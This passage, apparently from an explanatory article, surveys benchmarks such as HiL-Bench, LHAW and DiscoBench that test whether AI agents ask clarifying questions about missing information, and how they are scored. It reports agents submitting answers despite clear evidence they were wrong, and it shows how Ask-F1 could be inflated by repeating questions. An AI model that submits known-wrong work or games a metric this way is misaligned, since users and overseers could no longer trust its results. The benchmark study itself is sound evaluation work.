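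Logic problems remained difficult, although models mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one in only 0.6% of cases. When two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model named the exact set of missing facts in more than 40% of problems with two missing, or 20% of those with three. Telling models how many facts were missing helped only a little. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are better evidence of which part of the task is hard than of what the best current assistants can do.

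Models generally collected more of what they needed by asking one question at a time than by sending the same number of questions together, presumably because each reply helps them choose the next question. For 12 of 14 models, conversations with a poor first question but a useful second one ended with enough information almost as often as those that started well, within 5 percentage points. Order mattered more in the medical problems, where asking the right questions in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model eventually obtained every fact.

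MT-InfoSeek treats every question as an equal burden, but a person might prefer to answer three questions at once, so it doesn't give an assistant a good reason to send a user five separate messages. The number of questions needed also depends on the replies. If a user leaves out both the minutes they use and plan B's price per minute, the assistant usually needs to ask for both. If the user says they never make calls, plan B costs $8 whatever the price per minute, so one question is enough.

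### Removing details from long tasks

A program can prove that a fact is necessary to solve a logic problem, but nobody can prove this for a task like preparing a payroll, so *LHAW* relies on trial and error. The paper, from the data company Scale AI, takes tasks from three existing benchmarks, which cover office work in a simulated software company, bug fixes in real code, and tasks that need a range of online tools.

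They started by dropping tasks that agents couldn't do anyway. Of 731 coding problems, 417 had enough separate tests to measure partial progress, and all three reference models solved 100 of those in at least one of three attempts. The office tasks were harder, so the team settled for 13 on which agents passed at least half of the checkpoints on average.

A language model then picked out details that could be removed. These concerned the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the background. It scored each detail 0, 0.5 or 1 for how much damage a wrong value would do (criticality) and for how easily an agent could recover it (guessability). The two scores combine into one:

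priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

In the phone request, the minutes would score 1 if only the user knows them and 0.5 if the assistant can open a bill that lists them. The detail "mostly in the evening" would score 0.

The team compared deleting a detail with replacing it with something vague, such as "the file". Vague wording was harder for the agent. On the office tasks, it succeeded on 19% of the vague versions and 30% of the versions with a deletion, apparently because missing details are easier to notice, while vague phrases lead to confident wrong guesses. The published set uses deletion, so it may be somewhat easier than requests from real users, who are often vague.

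The shortened tasks were then sorted into the three classes described earlier, based on trial runs by agents. The final set has 285 variants: 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. The benign variants serve as controls. However, a missing detail counts as benign if it makes no difference or if agents can find or guess it, so this group mixes the third and fourth versions of the phone request. A tester who wants to know whether an assistant looks things up before asking should separate these two cases.

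The team tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, and Claude 4.5 Opus and Sonnet, but didn't run Opus on the coding tasks. The table shows the models' average rate of success in at least one of three attempts.

| Tasks | Complete request | Detail missing, nobody to ask | Detail missing, simulated user available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| Office work | 66% | 30% | 37% |
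| Coding | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Models differed widely in how often they asked, which the averages don't show. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91% when it had a user to ask. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts, and its success rate stayed at 79%.

The agents' instructions warned them that the task might be missing critical information and told them to use the question tool, so the test measures how well agents ask after a hint, which real users don't usually give. Which variants count as "outcome-critical" also depends on which agents ran the trials. Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical coding variants with nobody to ask, while GPT-5.2 solved none. One model may be able to work out a detail that another has to ask for, so testers should repeat the trials when they test a stronger model.

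### Gaps that appear during a search

An assistant can't always tell at the start that something is missing. A request about plan B may seem complete until the assistant looks it up and finds that the carrier sells two plans under that name. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a test built around such cases. It has 211 questions, mostly written in Chinese, with 463 ambiguities in total. Each question takes several searches to answer.

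To create a question, the team builds a chain of facts and looks for a link with close alternatives. They then replace the detail that identifies the correct link with one that fits several. One question originally mentioned a game that won a particular bronze prize. The new version says only that the game "won an award", which is true of two games from the same studio. An agent that picks the wrong game can still find its publisher and continue without any sign of the mistake. People check that one clue from the user would resolve each ambiguity.

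About one in nine of the ambiguities (53) concerns a missing standard. These are the closest examples in these datasets to an incomplete comparison. One question asks about a city that ranks in the top three for beer festivals, which is Munich if the ranking covers the world and Harbin if it covers only China. Another 125 are false statements, such as a made-up nickname for the Netherlands. These test whether an agent questions a mistake, which is a different skill from noticing an omission.

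The best agent, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43% of the questions correctly, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 41%. On versions without the ambiguities, they got 71% and 81%. Without a search tool, they got 2% and 20%, so they couldn't have answered most of the questions from memory.

Tao and colleagues also compared what agents did at 146 ambiguous steps that nine models all reached:

| What the agent did | Average success at that step |
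|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed after three searches or fewer | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |

Asking before any search was too rare to include. The results suggest that asking works, guessing is close to a coin toss, and more searching doesn't help. The conclusion about asking is fairly safe because the simulated user holds a clue that settles the ambiguity, and asking beat guessing by about 30 points or more for every model. The conclusion about searching is weaker because the agents chose when to keep searching, and they may have searched most at the hardest steps. A better experiment would make the same agent, at the same step, ask in one run and guess in another.

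A correct final answer is poor evidence that an agent handled a gap well, because an agent that never notices the ambiguity will often pick the right candidate by chance when only two or three fit.

The instructions in the main test didn't mention ambiguity. Adding a reminder to look out for it and ask if necessary raised average accuracy over ten models from 29% to 34%, but the effect varied by model. Claude Opus 4.7 asked 1.05 questions per task instead of 0.58, but its accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%. Testers should therefore run both versions, since a reminder can change how often an agent asks without making it more successful.

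### Who answers the questions

Real people would make the best test users, but they are slow and expensive, and their replies to the same question can vary. Tests usually use programs to simulate users instead, and the choice of program can change the results considerably.

Some tests fix the user's replies in advance. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses whole conversations written beforehand, and at each turn the model under test only decides whether to ask or answer. Every model sees the same text, so the test is easy to run and repeat. But the replies respond to the question in the script rather than to the model's own, so a model gains nothing by asking a better question. In DiscoBench, the agent writes its own question, and the simulated user gives a prepared clue if the question addresses the ambiguity.

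*LHAW* uses free conversation. Its simulated user is a language model that sees the complete request, the shortened one and a list of what was removed. Under the basic instructions, it compares the two requests and supplies the exact missing information. This makes leaks likely, because an agent that asks "Is there anything else I should know?" may receive precisely the figure it needs. For the online tool tasks, *LHAW* uses stricter instructions, under which the simulated user may state only what the complete request contained and otherwise says it isn't sure or can't remember.

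Leaks happen even with careful instructions. Huang and colleagues checked 200 replies from the language model that plays the patient in their medical problems and found that 7% clearly didn't match the question. Most of these errors gave away a related fact, such as how long hair loss had lasted when the question was about its type. *Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a protocol designed to resist leaks for its 518 search queries.

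A very restrictive simulated user causes the opposite problem. *InteractComp* (2025), an earlier test of search agents, allowed only binary feedback, which Tao and colleagues criticize as unlike the way people describe what they want. A user limited to yes or no can answer "Do you call for more than two hours a month?" but not "How many minutes do you use?", although most people could answer both.

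The phone plans show how much depends on the simulated user. Suppose the assistant asks, "Can you tell me a bit about your usage?"

| Simulated user | Reply | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies whatever is missing | "I make about 85 minutes of calls a month." | Too high, since a vague question earned an exact figure |
| Gives a clue only if the question mentions minutes | "I'm not sure what you mean." | Too low, since most people would have understood |
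| Vague | "Not that much, I think." | Shows whether the assistant can follow up |
| Refuses | "Just pick one." | Shows whether the assistant can stop asking |

Luo and colleagues measured how much the type of user matters. They wrote 1,020 ambiguous requests and continued each one with six kinds of user: precise, vague, off-topic, contradictory, factually wrong and refusing. That gives 6,120 conversations. After a precise reply or a refusal, the model should answer. After any of the others, it should ask again. These are the shares of correct decisions for four of the ten models:

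| Model | Precise user | Vague user | Refusing user | Average over all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.6% | 36.5% | 72.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.4% | 85.1% | 39.0% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 95.5% | 14.5% | 72.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 94.8% | 35.6% | 74.8% |

If all the simulated users were precise, the small Qwen model would rank first of the ten models and Claude last, but if all were vague, Qwen would rank last and Claude second. Qwen tends to answer no matter what the user says, which is right when the user has been helpful or has refused. A test with only cooperative users would therefore reward answering regardless of the reply.

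However, the team defined the correct decision crudely, by the type of user, because they didn't mark which details each request needed. Some of Claude's "errors" with precise users may have been sensible questions about a second missing detail. The team also had no separate category for a conditional answer, which is probably the best response to someone who won't say how much they call.

Luo and colleagues also built a system, ClarifyAgent, that tracks what information is still missing and guesses the type of user. It raised a small Llama model's score from 71% to 88%. But it sorts users into the same six types that the test uses, so some of the gain may come from this overlap. A fairer test would include a type of user that the system had never encountered.

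Huang and colleagues varied their simulated user more narrowly. For the logic and biology problems, a program gives replies that are always consistent with the problem but can be more or less helpful. Suppose the assistant asks whether the user calls for more than an hour a month. A cooperative program would answer no, which leaves only plan B, while an adversarial one would answer yes, which leaves both plans possible. A third kind picks a possible reply at random and sometimes answers that it isn't sure.

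Models did best with the cooperative program, but the choice of program didn't change the main finding. In the biology problems, going from one missing fact to four cut the share of conversations that ended with enough information by 25 to 39 percentage points with the cooperative program, and by 30 to 42 with the random one. This finding probably changed less than the rankings in ClarifyMT-Bench did because none of the three programs wanders off the subject, contradicts itself or refuses to go on.

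Simulated users also don't get tired or annoyed. In *LHAW*, a language model reviewed the agents' questions and found fault with the wording in 97% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included questions, mostly because the agent had bundled several together. A simulated user answers every part of such a message, while a busy person might answer one part or give up. *IDRBench* (2026), a test for research agents, allows every model the same limited number of questions. This prevents endless asking, but a model can still waste its questions, so the scoring also needs to account for the burden on the user.

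Agents ask fewer questions when they are told the user is busy. *LHAW* told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was in a live session waiting to answer, or that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Having a user to ask raised checkpoint completion by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. Test results therefore depend on how the instructions describe the user, even if the simulated user behaves the same way.

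Most of these simulated users also know the missing fact, whereas many real people don't know how many minutes they use. This makes asking look more useful in the test, relative to opening the bill, than it would be in practice. For the phone plans, a tester could run the second version with three users: one who gives the exact figure when asked, one who says "not that much, I think", and one who says "just pick one". With the first, asking and then recommending a plan is fine. With the second, the assistant could ask whether they call for more than two hours a month. With the third, it should stop asking and give the condition that determines which plan is better.

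## Scoring questions so that neither silence nor constant asking wins

The simplest score, a count of how often the assistant asks, doesn't distinguish necessary questions from unnecessary ones. Suppose a tester gives two assistants 100 phone-plan requests, 50 with a decisive gap and 50 control items. One assistant asks on 30 of the gaps and 5 of the controls, while the other asks on 5 of the gaps and 30 of the controls. Both ask 35% of the time, so they get the same score, although only the first asks mostly when it should.

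### Recall, precision and what they leave out

Recall is the share of decisive gaps the assistant asked about. For the first assistant, that is 30 out of 50, or 0.60. Precision is the share of its questions that were needed, which is 30 out of 35, or 0.86. Neither measure is enough alone, because an assistant that always asks has perfect recall, and one that asks a single needed question and then guesses 99 times has perfect precision.

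F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. If recall is 1.0 and precision is 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.55 but F1 is only 0.18.

Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of two shares: the gaps on which the assistant asked, and the control items on which it didn't.

| Assistant | Recall | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
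|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Never asks | 0.00 | Undefined | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Asks on 30 gaps and 5 controls | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The assistant that always asks scores almost as well on F1 as the selective one, because F1 doesn't count the 45 control items on which the selective assistant correctly asked nothing. Balanced accuracy separates the two clearly. On that measure, any assistant that ignores the content of the request scores 0.50 on average, whether it always asks, never asks or flips a coin.

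F1 also depends on how many control items the tester includes. Suppose the test has 60 gaps and 40 controls, and the selective assistant still asks on 60% of gaps and 10% of controls. Its F1 is 0.72, but an assistant that always asks now scores 0.75. The ranking has reversed, although both assistants behave as before and their balanced accuracies are unchanged.

Balanced accuracy has a built-in assumption of its own, which is that missing every gap is exactly as bad as asking on every control. A cost-weighted score lets the tester choose the weights instead:

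total cost = (gaps missed × cost of a missed gap) + (questions asked × cost of a question)

In the earlier phone-plan example, a question cost the user $0.50, and guessing at 60% confidence lost them $3.20 on average. At those prices, the selective assistant costs its users $81.50 over the 100 requests, mostly because of the 20 gaps it missed. Always asking costs $50 and never asking costs $160. The assistant that always asks is therefore the cheapest of the three, even though its balanced accuracy is no better than a coin flip's. If a missed gap costs only $1, the selective assistant is cheapest at $37.50, and the other two cost $50 each.

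The costs also depend on how many requests have a decisive gap. Half do in this test, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. GPT-4o labelled 18% of queries incomplete for Malaviya and colleagues. At that share, always asking would still cost $50 per 100 requests. Even if each missed gap cost $3.20, the selective assistant would cost about $33 and the silent one about $58. Testers should therefore publish recall and the rate of needless asking separately, so that readers can apply their own costs and mix of requests.

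### How HiL-Bench works

HiL-Bench, which Scale AI released in April 2026, scores questions during long technical tasks. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, describe 300 tasks. Half ask an agent to change the code of a real software project, and half ask it to write a database query that answers a question in plain English. The team took the tasks from two existing benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and BIRD, and had specialists plant three to five gaps in each. They call these gaps blockers. There are 1,131 in total, of three kinds:

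| Kind | Share | Database example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | Count the "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | Include "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently |
| Contradictory information | 22% | Report on northern California schools, naming southern ones |

Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or by guessing a common default, such as three retries after a failed connection. They also required each gap to have one exact answer that didn't give away the answer to another. The team then tested each task. Reference models had to fail at least 95% of the time when they had no one to ask, and at least one model had to succeed in nearly 90% of attempts when given every answer at the start.

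Most of the gaps appear only as the agent works. It may not realise that "overall rating" is unclear until it opens the database and finds seven columns with similar names. In a test of this, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database requests when it could explore the databases, but only 11% when it could not. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often in the wording of the request itself.

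The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human. An open language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with a register of the planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the agent gets the exact answer. Otherwise it gets the words "irrelevant question". A question that is too broad gets no answer, and a question that covers several gaps gets the answer to one at most.

The main score, Ask-F1, applies the F1 formula to individual questions and gaps:

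- precision = questions that target a registered gap / all questions asked
- recall = gaps resolved by at least one question / all registered gaps

In the team's example, an agent asks 50 questions and finds four of a task's five gaps. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, which gives it an Ask-F1 of 14.5%, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything it can think of.

### What the first models did

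The figures below are from April 2026. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts produces a correct solution.

| Model | Passed, full information | Passed, had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
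| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% |
| **Coding tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33% |

Models passed 86% to 91% of database tasks when given full information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for what was missing. The coding results were worse. Trinh and colleagues suggest that coding agents know so much common engineering practice that they use it to fill gaps. A gap in a company's own definitions is easier to recognise.

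Part of the fall comes from the scoring, because an agent must resolve every gap to pass and a typical task has about four. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each gap, it finds all four in only 14% of attempts. Recall therefore better measures how often agents noticed gaps and asked about them, but it was still poor.

The simulated colleague also makes mistakes. It recognised 91% of the questions that human labellers had marked as valid. At that rate, an agent that asked one good question about each of four gaps would get all four answers about 69% of the time, assuming the errors were independent. The agent could rephrase a rejected question, but the rejection would still lower its precision. The team added more phrasings to the register for the tasks where recognition was worst, so these errors probably explain only a small part of the low scores.

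### How each model family failed

Trinh and colleagues had another language model sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by type. They describe a different pattern for each family.

GPT models tended to act confidently on false assumptions. When asked to find people with mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, it used an economic resilience column that the documentation said didn't exist in the live database. These models asked fewer than two questions per task on average, and the ways they failed barely changed when they had someone to ask.

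Gemini 3.1 Pro asked many more questions on database tasks, averaging 6.6 per task, but only 36% of them were about information that was missing. When it had nobody to ask, it often explored without running the necessary query. It was more likely to act when ask_human was available, though often wrongly.

Claude Opus 4.6 explored at length and was the only model that explicitly reported that a task was impossible. The team classed a failure as "alignment" when an agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In 45% of Claude's alignment failures, it submitted an answer despite having clear evidence that the answer was wrong.

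The 45% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it represents nine of only 20 failed database attempts, and Claude had nobody to ask in all nine. With ask_human available, the shares were similar, at 8 of 20 (40%) for Claude and 12 of 34 (35%) for GPT-5.3-Codex.

The team also says that each family's pattern holds across both kinds of task, but the coding figures don't support this well. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the April version of the same paper by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, charts failures on coding tasks where the models had nobody to ask. Submitting despite clear evidence of an error supposedly distinguishes Claude, but it made up a smaller share of alignment failures for Claude (40%) than for Gemini (75%) or GPT-5.3-Codex (100%). The GPT pattern holds up better, at least for GPT-5.4, whose most common reasoning failure in both kinds of task was a false belief.

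### Instructions and later models

Those experiments ran every model inside SWE-agent, a research program that lets a language model work on code. Most developers instead use commercial products, which have their own instructions and tools for asking questions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 27 May 2026) reported results for several of these products. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 passed 7% of tasks and asked roughly one question for every two attempts. Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7 passed 3%.

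They then gave the agents the ask_human tool with detailed guidance on when and how to ask. One version said the agent must ask or fail the task, and forbade it to infer answers from the existing code. Codex's questions rose to 4.7 per attempt, and it passed 53% of tasks. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt than before and passed 12%, and no instructions the team tried got it above 15%. A score on this test therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, and a low score doesn't show that the model can't ask.

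Newer models do much better. A revised version of the HiL-Bench paper adds GPT-5.5, which passed 29% of all tasks in SWE-agent with an Ask-F1 of 53%. It was the first model to resolve more than half the gaps in coding tasks. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard had 41 entries. Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 (77.3) and Grok 4.7 (76.0). Lower entries included GPT-6 Astra (65.3), Gemini 4 Argon (62.0) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59.0).

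Scale Labs doesn't label these scores, but they look like percentages of tasks passed. For example, 239 passes out of 300 would give the leader's score exactly. They don't all match the paper, however:

| Model | Tasks passed, in the paper | Leaderboard, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 35 |
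| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 4 |

Four of the six models gained 11 to 15 points and the other two hardly moved. Scale Labs doesn't explain why, but it may have rerun some models with different settings. Comparing entries within the leaderboard is therefore safer than comparing the paper's 24% for Opus 4.6 with the current 80. Within the leaderboard, the best Claude score has still risen from 38 to 77 since Opus 4.6.

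Muse Wonder's score is about what Opus 4.6 achieved in April with every answer supplied at the start, averaged over both kinds of task. Scale Labs gives no full-information scores for the newer models, so the gap may not have closed. Given every answer, those models might now pass nearly everything. Developers may also have trained on the 200 tasks that Scale AI made public. Separate scores for the 100 private tasks would help rule that out.

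The larger problem is that the leaderboard gives no Ask-F1 for the newer models. An agent that passed a task after asking four good questions would get the same credit as one that passed after asking 50, so these scores show that agents now get the answers they need, but not how much they bother people to get them.

### Testing the metric

Ask-F1 was designed to prevent that kind of success, but it only partly does. All 300 tasks in HiL-Bench contain gaps, so there are no complete tasks to serve as controls. Precision is the share of questions that hit a registered gap, so it doesn't measure how often an agent refrains from asking when nothing is missing. An agent that asks four questions about every task, complete or not, could have perfect precision here because each task in the benchmark has about four gaps.

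This makes the Codex result hard to interpret. Telling an agent that it will fail unless it asks is good advice on a test where every task is incomplete. The same instruction might make the agent unbearable to use on ordinary work, and HiL-Bench doesn't test for that. Scale AI could fix this easily because it already has a complete version of every task. It could leave ask_human switched on for those and count the questions, which would supply 300 controls and allow a balanced accuracy score.

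*From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) adds a different kind of control in Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. A person or program playing the operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. An optimisation program works out which of these facts would change the best plan and which sound similar but make no difference. For the phone plans, a pair of questions about these two kinds of fact might be "How many minutes do you call in a month?" and "How many minutes does your longest call last?"

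Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. Even a model with the best figure from each range (52% and 32%) would have a balanced accuracy of only 0.60, if the irrelevant facts are treated as controls. An agent can therefore ask plausible questions on the right subject with little idea of which answers it needs. Ask-F1 would penalize some of this, since HiL-Bench counts irrelevant questions against precision, but HiL-Bench has no matched pairs to show whether an agent can tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

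An agent can also raise its Ask-F1 by repeating questions. As Trinh and colleagues write the formula, a question counts towards precision if it targets any registered gap, even one the agent has already resolved. If the agent that finds four of five gaps with 50 questions then repeats one of its successful questions 50 times, its precision rises from 8% to 54% and its Ask-F1 from 14.5% to 64%. The models tested in April don't seem to have done this. On database tasks, for instance, Claude asked roughly 2.4 relevant questions per task and resolved roughly 2.4 gaps. But a developer who trained a model directly on the formula could reward repetition, though the team's own training reward penalises repeats.

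Precision can be too harsh as well. The register contains only the gaps that the specialists planted, so a sensible question about anything else counts as irrelevant. So does a broad question that a human colleague would have answered helpfully.

### How the averages are computed

A single Ask-F1 score for 150 tasks can mean several things. Suppose an agent does two tasks with four gaps each. In the first, it asks four questions, and all of them address a gap. In the second, it asks 16 questions, and only one does.

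| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Pool all the questions and gaps, then compute F1 | 0.36 |
| Compute F1 for each task, then average | 0.55 |
| Average precision and recall over tasks, then compute F1 | 0.57 |

Pooling is the strictest method here because the 16 questions in the second task dominate the precision. It also avoids computing precision for each task, which is undefined when the agent asks nothing.

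HiL-Bench says only that it aggregates the scores by domain, but it appears to pool the questions from both domains. Gemini asked 2.7 questions per coding task with 47.5% precision, and 6.6 per database task with 35.6%. Pooling these gives 39%, the combined precision in the paper, while a plain average of the two domains would give 42%. The eight Ask-F1 values in the April results also match the harmonic mean of the precision and recall beside them, apart from rounding.

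The paper's prose doesn't match its table. The prose gives an average Ask-F1 of 40.5% for database tasks and 37.4% for coding, but the table's values average 39.1% and 35.0%. It also gives the best pass rates as 38% and 12%, instead of 39% and 9%. *HiL-Bench*, Scale AI's announcement of 20 April (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), gives the same 38% and 12%, so these figures probably come from an earlier draft. The differences are too small to affect the conclusions, but the table is the better source for comparing a new model with the old ones.

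### What Ask-F1 leaves out

The scoring ignores timing, so a question counts the same whether the agent asks it before starting or after building everything on a wrong guess. An assistant that signs the user up for a two-year contract and then asks how many minutes they use still gets full marks for recall. HiL-Dynamics addresses this by plotting when agents explore, ask and write. In SWE-agent, GPT models asked early, while Claude models explored first. But GPT-5.5 explored more before asking when it ran in Codex, so the order depends partly on the product. Neither order is always better, because an agent that asks early may ask about something it could have looked up, and one that asks late may have to redo work.

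Ask-F1 also does not measure the burden on the user. "Do you call for more than two hours a month?" and "Please list your calls for the last six months" each count as one question. HiL-Bench discourages agents from saving users' time by combining questions, because an agent that asks three questions in one sentence gets an answer to at most one of them.

In HiL-Bench, a question's wording matters only if it affects whether the simulated colleague recognises what information is missing. The simulated colleague isn't confused by jargon, and once it recognises the gap, it always gives the exact answer. People are less reliable. In the 79 sessions Zhou collected with 19 participants, 43% of human replies to an agent's wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. A question that works in HiL-Bench might therefore need a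 follow-up with a real colleague.

Ask-F1 also counts every gap equally, so failing to ask for a log file's name lowers an agent's score as much as failing to ask which customers to bill. This is less of a problem in HiL-Bench, where every gap must prevent a correct solution, but a test based on everyday requests would need to weight gaps by how much they matter.

For everyday comparisons, the most important omission is that the score gives no credit for stating an assumption. An agent that writes "I counted pit stops under 25 seconds as quick; tell me if you use another limit" gets zero recall for that gap, the same as an agent that picks 25 seconds and says nothing. This is defensible in HiL-Bench, where the reviewers chose gaps that are almost impossible to guess, but it is a poor rule for the phone plans, where guesses are often right and a correction takes a few words.

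A cost-weighted score can give an assistant credit for stating its assumptions, even when its recall and F1 are zero because it never asks. In the earlier calculation, saying "Plan B, assuming about 40 minutes" costs users an average of $0.20 if they correct every mistake, while a question costs $0.50. Over the 50 requests with decisive gaps, stating assumptions costs $10 and asking costs $25. But if users notice only half of the 20 wrong assumptions, each one they miss costs them $8, and the total for stating assumptions rises to $85. To score stated assumptions fairly, a tester therefore has to find out how often real users catch the wrong ones.

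## Finding out whether an assistant missed the gap or saw it and did not ask

An assistant that replies "Plan A is cheaper" without asking about minutes has failed the test, but the reply doesn't show why. There are at least four possible causes:

- The assistant didn't notice that the minutes were missing.
- It noticed, but this had no effect on what it did.
- It decided that a guess was good enough, because most people call for more than two hours a month.
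- It had no one to ask, for example because it was running in an automated test that reads one reply and stops.

The remedy depends on why the assistant didn't ask. Instructing it to ask about missing information won't help if it can't tell when information is missing, and practice at spotting gaps won't help if it already spots them.

### Putting the same request in four ways

A tester can narrow down the cause by giving the assistant the phone-plan request in four versions, each in a new conversation.

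| Version | What the tester adds to the request | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Nothing | What the assistant does by default |
| Judge | "Don't answer yet. Is anything missing that you would need?" | Whether it can find the gap when told to look |
| Choose | "Decide whether to answer, ask me something or say you can't answer." | Whether it thinks the gap justifies a question |
| Invite | "I'm here if you have any questions before you answer." | Whether it asks once it knows someone will reply |

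Each version needs a control item in which the user says they call for 85 minutes a month. The tester should also run each version several times, because replies vary.

The replies to the first version need sorting before the others are useful. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents behave on everyday tasks, has a suitable scheme. It finds the first missing fact that could change the result and classifies the agent's first response to it: the agent asks and waits, asks while going ahead, states an assumption, makes an assumption without stating it, or leaves out part of the answer without explanation. Only the last two leave it unclear whether the agent missed the gap, since an agent that asks or states an assumption has evidently noticed that something is missing.

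If the assistant identifies the minutes as missing in the Judge version but still answers without asking in the Choose version, it may have weighed the risk and found it small. To check, the tester can change the request to "Sign me up for the cheaper one for two years", where the wrong plan could cost the user $192. If the assistant now asks, it was probably weighing the risk. If it signs the user up without asking, its earlier answer looks less like a considered guess.

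The prompt in *LHAW* combined a hint about missing information with a tool for asking, so an agent that starts asking after such a prompt may have needed the hint or the tool. A tester can find out which by offering the tool without the hint, then adding the hint in a separate run.

### What models recognise when told to look

Su and Cardie, in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared the Answer and Judge versions on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset based on real Google searches. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, like "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Ten models answered all the questions and, in a separate run, judged whether each was ambiguous. Another model then checked the answers for clarifying questions.

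Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when judging. When answering, none asked a clarifying question for more than 5% of them, and seven did so for less than 1%. The table gives results for six of the models.

| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous / clear questions | Balanced accuracy of the judgment | Asked: ambiguous / clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
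| GPT-4o | 80% / 62% | 59% | 0.5% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% / 52% | 62% | 0.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% / 6% | 55% | 0.5% / 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 55% / 30% | 62% | 2.3% / 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 69% / 62% | 54% | 4.9% / 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% / 68% | 51% | 1.9% / 2.8% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect that a question is ambiguous but don't show it, and they suspect that training rewards direct answers. The models certainly behave inconsistently; GPT-4o, for example, labeled most of the questions ambiguous but answered nearly all of them without asking for clarification.

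It's a stretch to say the models knew which questions were ambiguous, though, because they were not much better than chance at telling them from clear ones. Balanced accuracy, which is 50% for a coin flip, ranged from 51% to 62% across the ten models. Some questions labelled clear may have been ambiguous, but that doesn't explain much of this, because GPT-4o also called 65% of the rewritten questions ambiguous, and people had written those to have a single meaning. If GPT-4o had asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have bothered users on 62% of the clear ones, so they may well have been better off because it didn't ask.

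When each question came with Wikipedia passages, the models asked even less often. Claude Sonnet's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%. Yet the models got better at judging the questions, with average balanced accuracy rising from 56% to 60%. Su and Cardie think the models treat the text as a sign that a question is answerable. If so, an assistant given both carriers' price lists may be less likely to ask how many minutes of calls the user makes, even though the lists don't contain that information.

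The experiment leaves room for other causes of the silence. Su and Cardie asked the models to answer the questions directly, which may itself have discouraged clarifying questions, and the test ended after one reply. They print the prompt for judging but not the one for answering, so it's hard to tell how strong the discouragement was. The models are also old, dating from 2023 to 2025. (The text names Claude 3.5 models, while one appendix table lists Claude 4.5.)

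Newer models still rarely ask by default. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 queries sent to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. Seven models, from small open models to frontier ones, asked about fewer than 11% of the incomplete queries, and larger models did no better. These figures correspond to the Answer version alone, so they don't show whether the models missed the gaps or saw them and did not ask.

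A gap like the missing minutes may also be harder to recognise than anything in AmbigQA. When the models in Su and Cardie's test explained why a question was ambiguous, they pointed to people or things that share a name more often than humans did, and to an unstated scope less often. Huang and colleagues argue that a missing fact about the user leaves even less trace in the wording.

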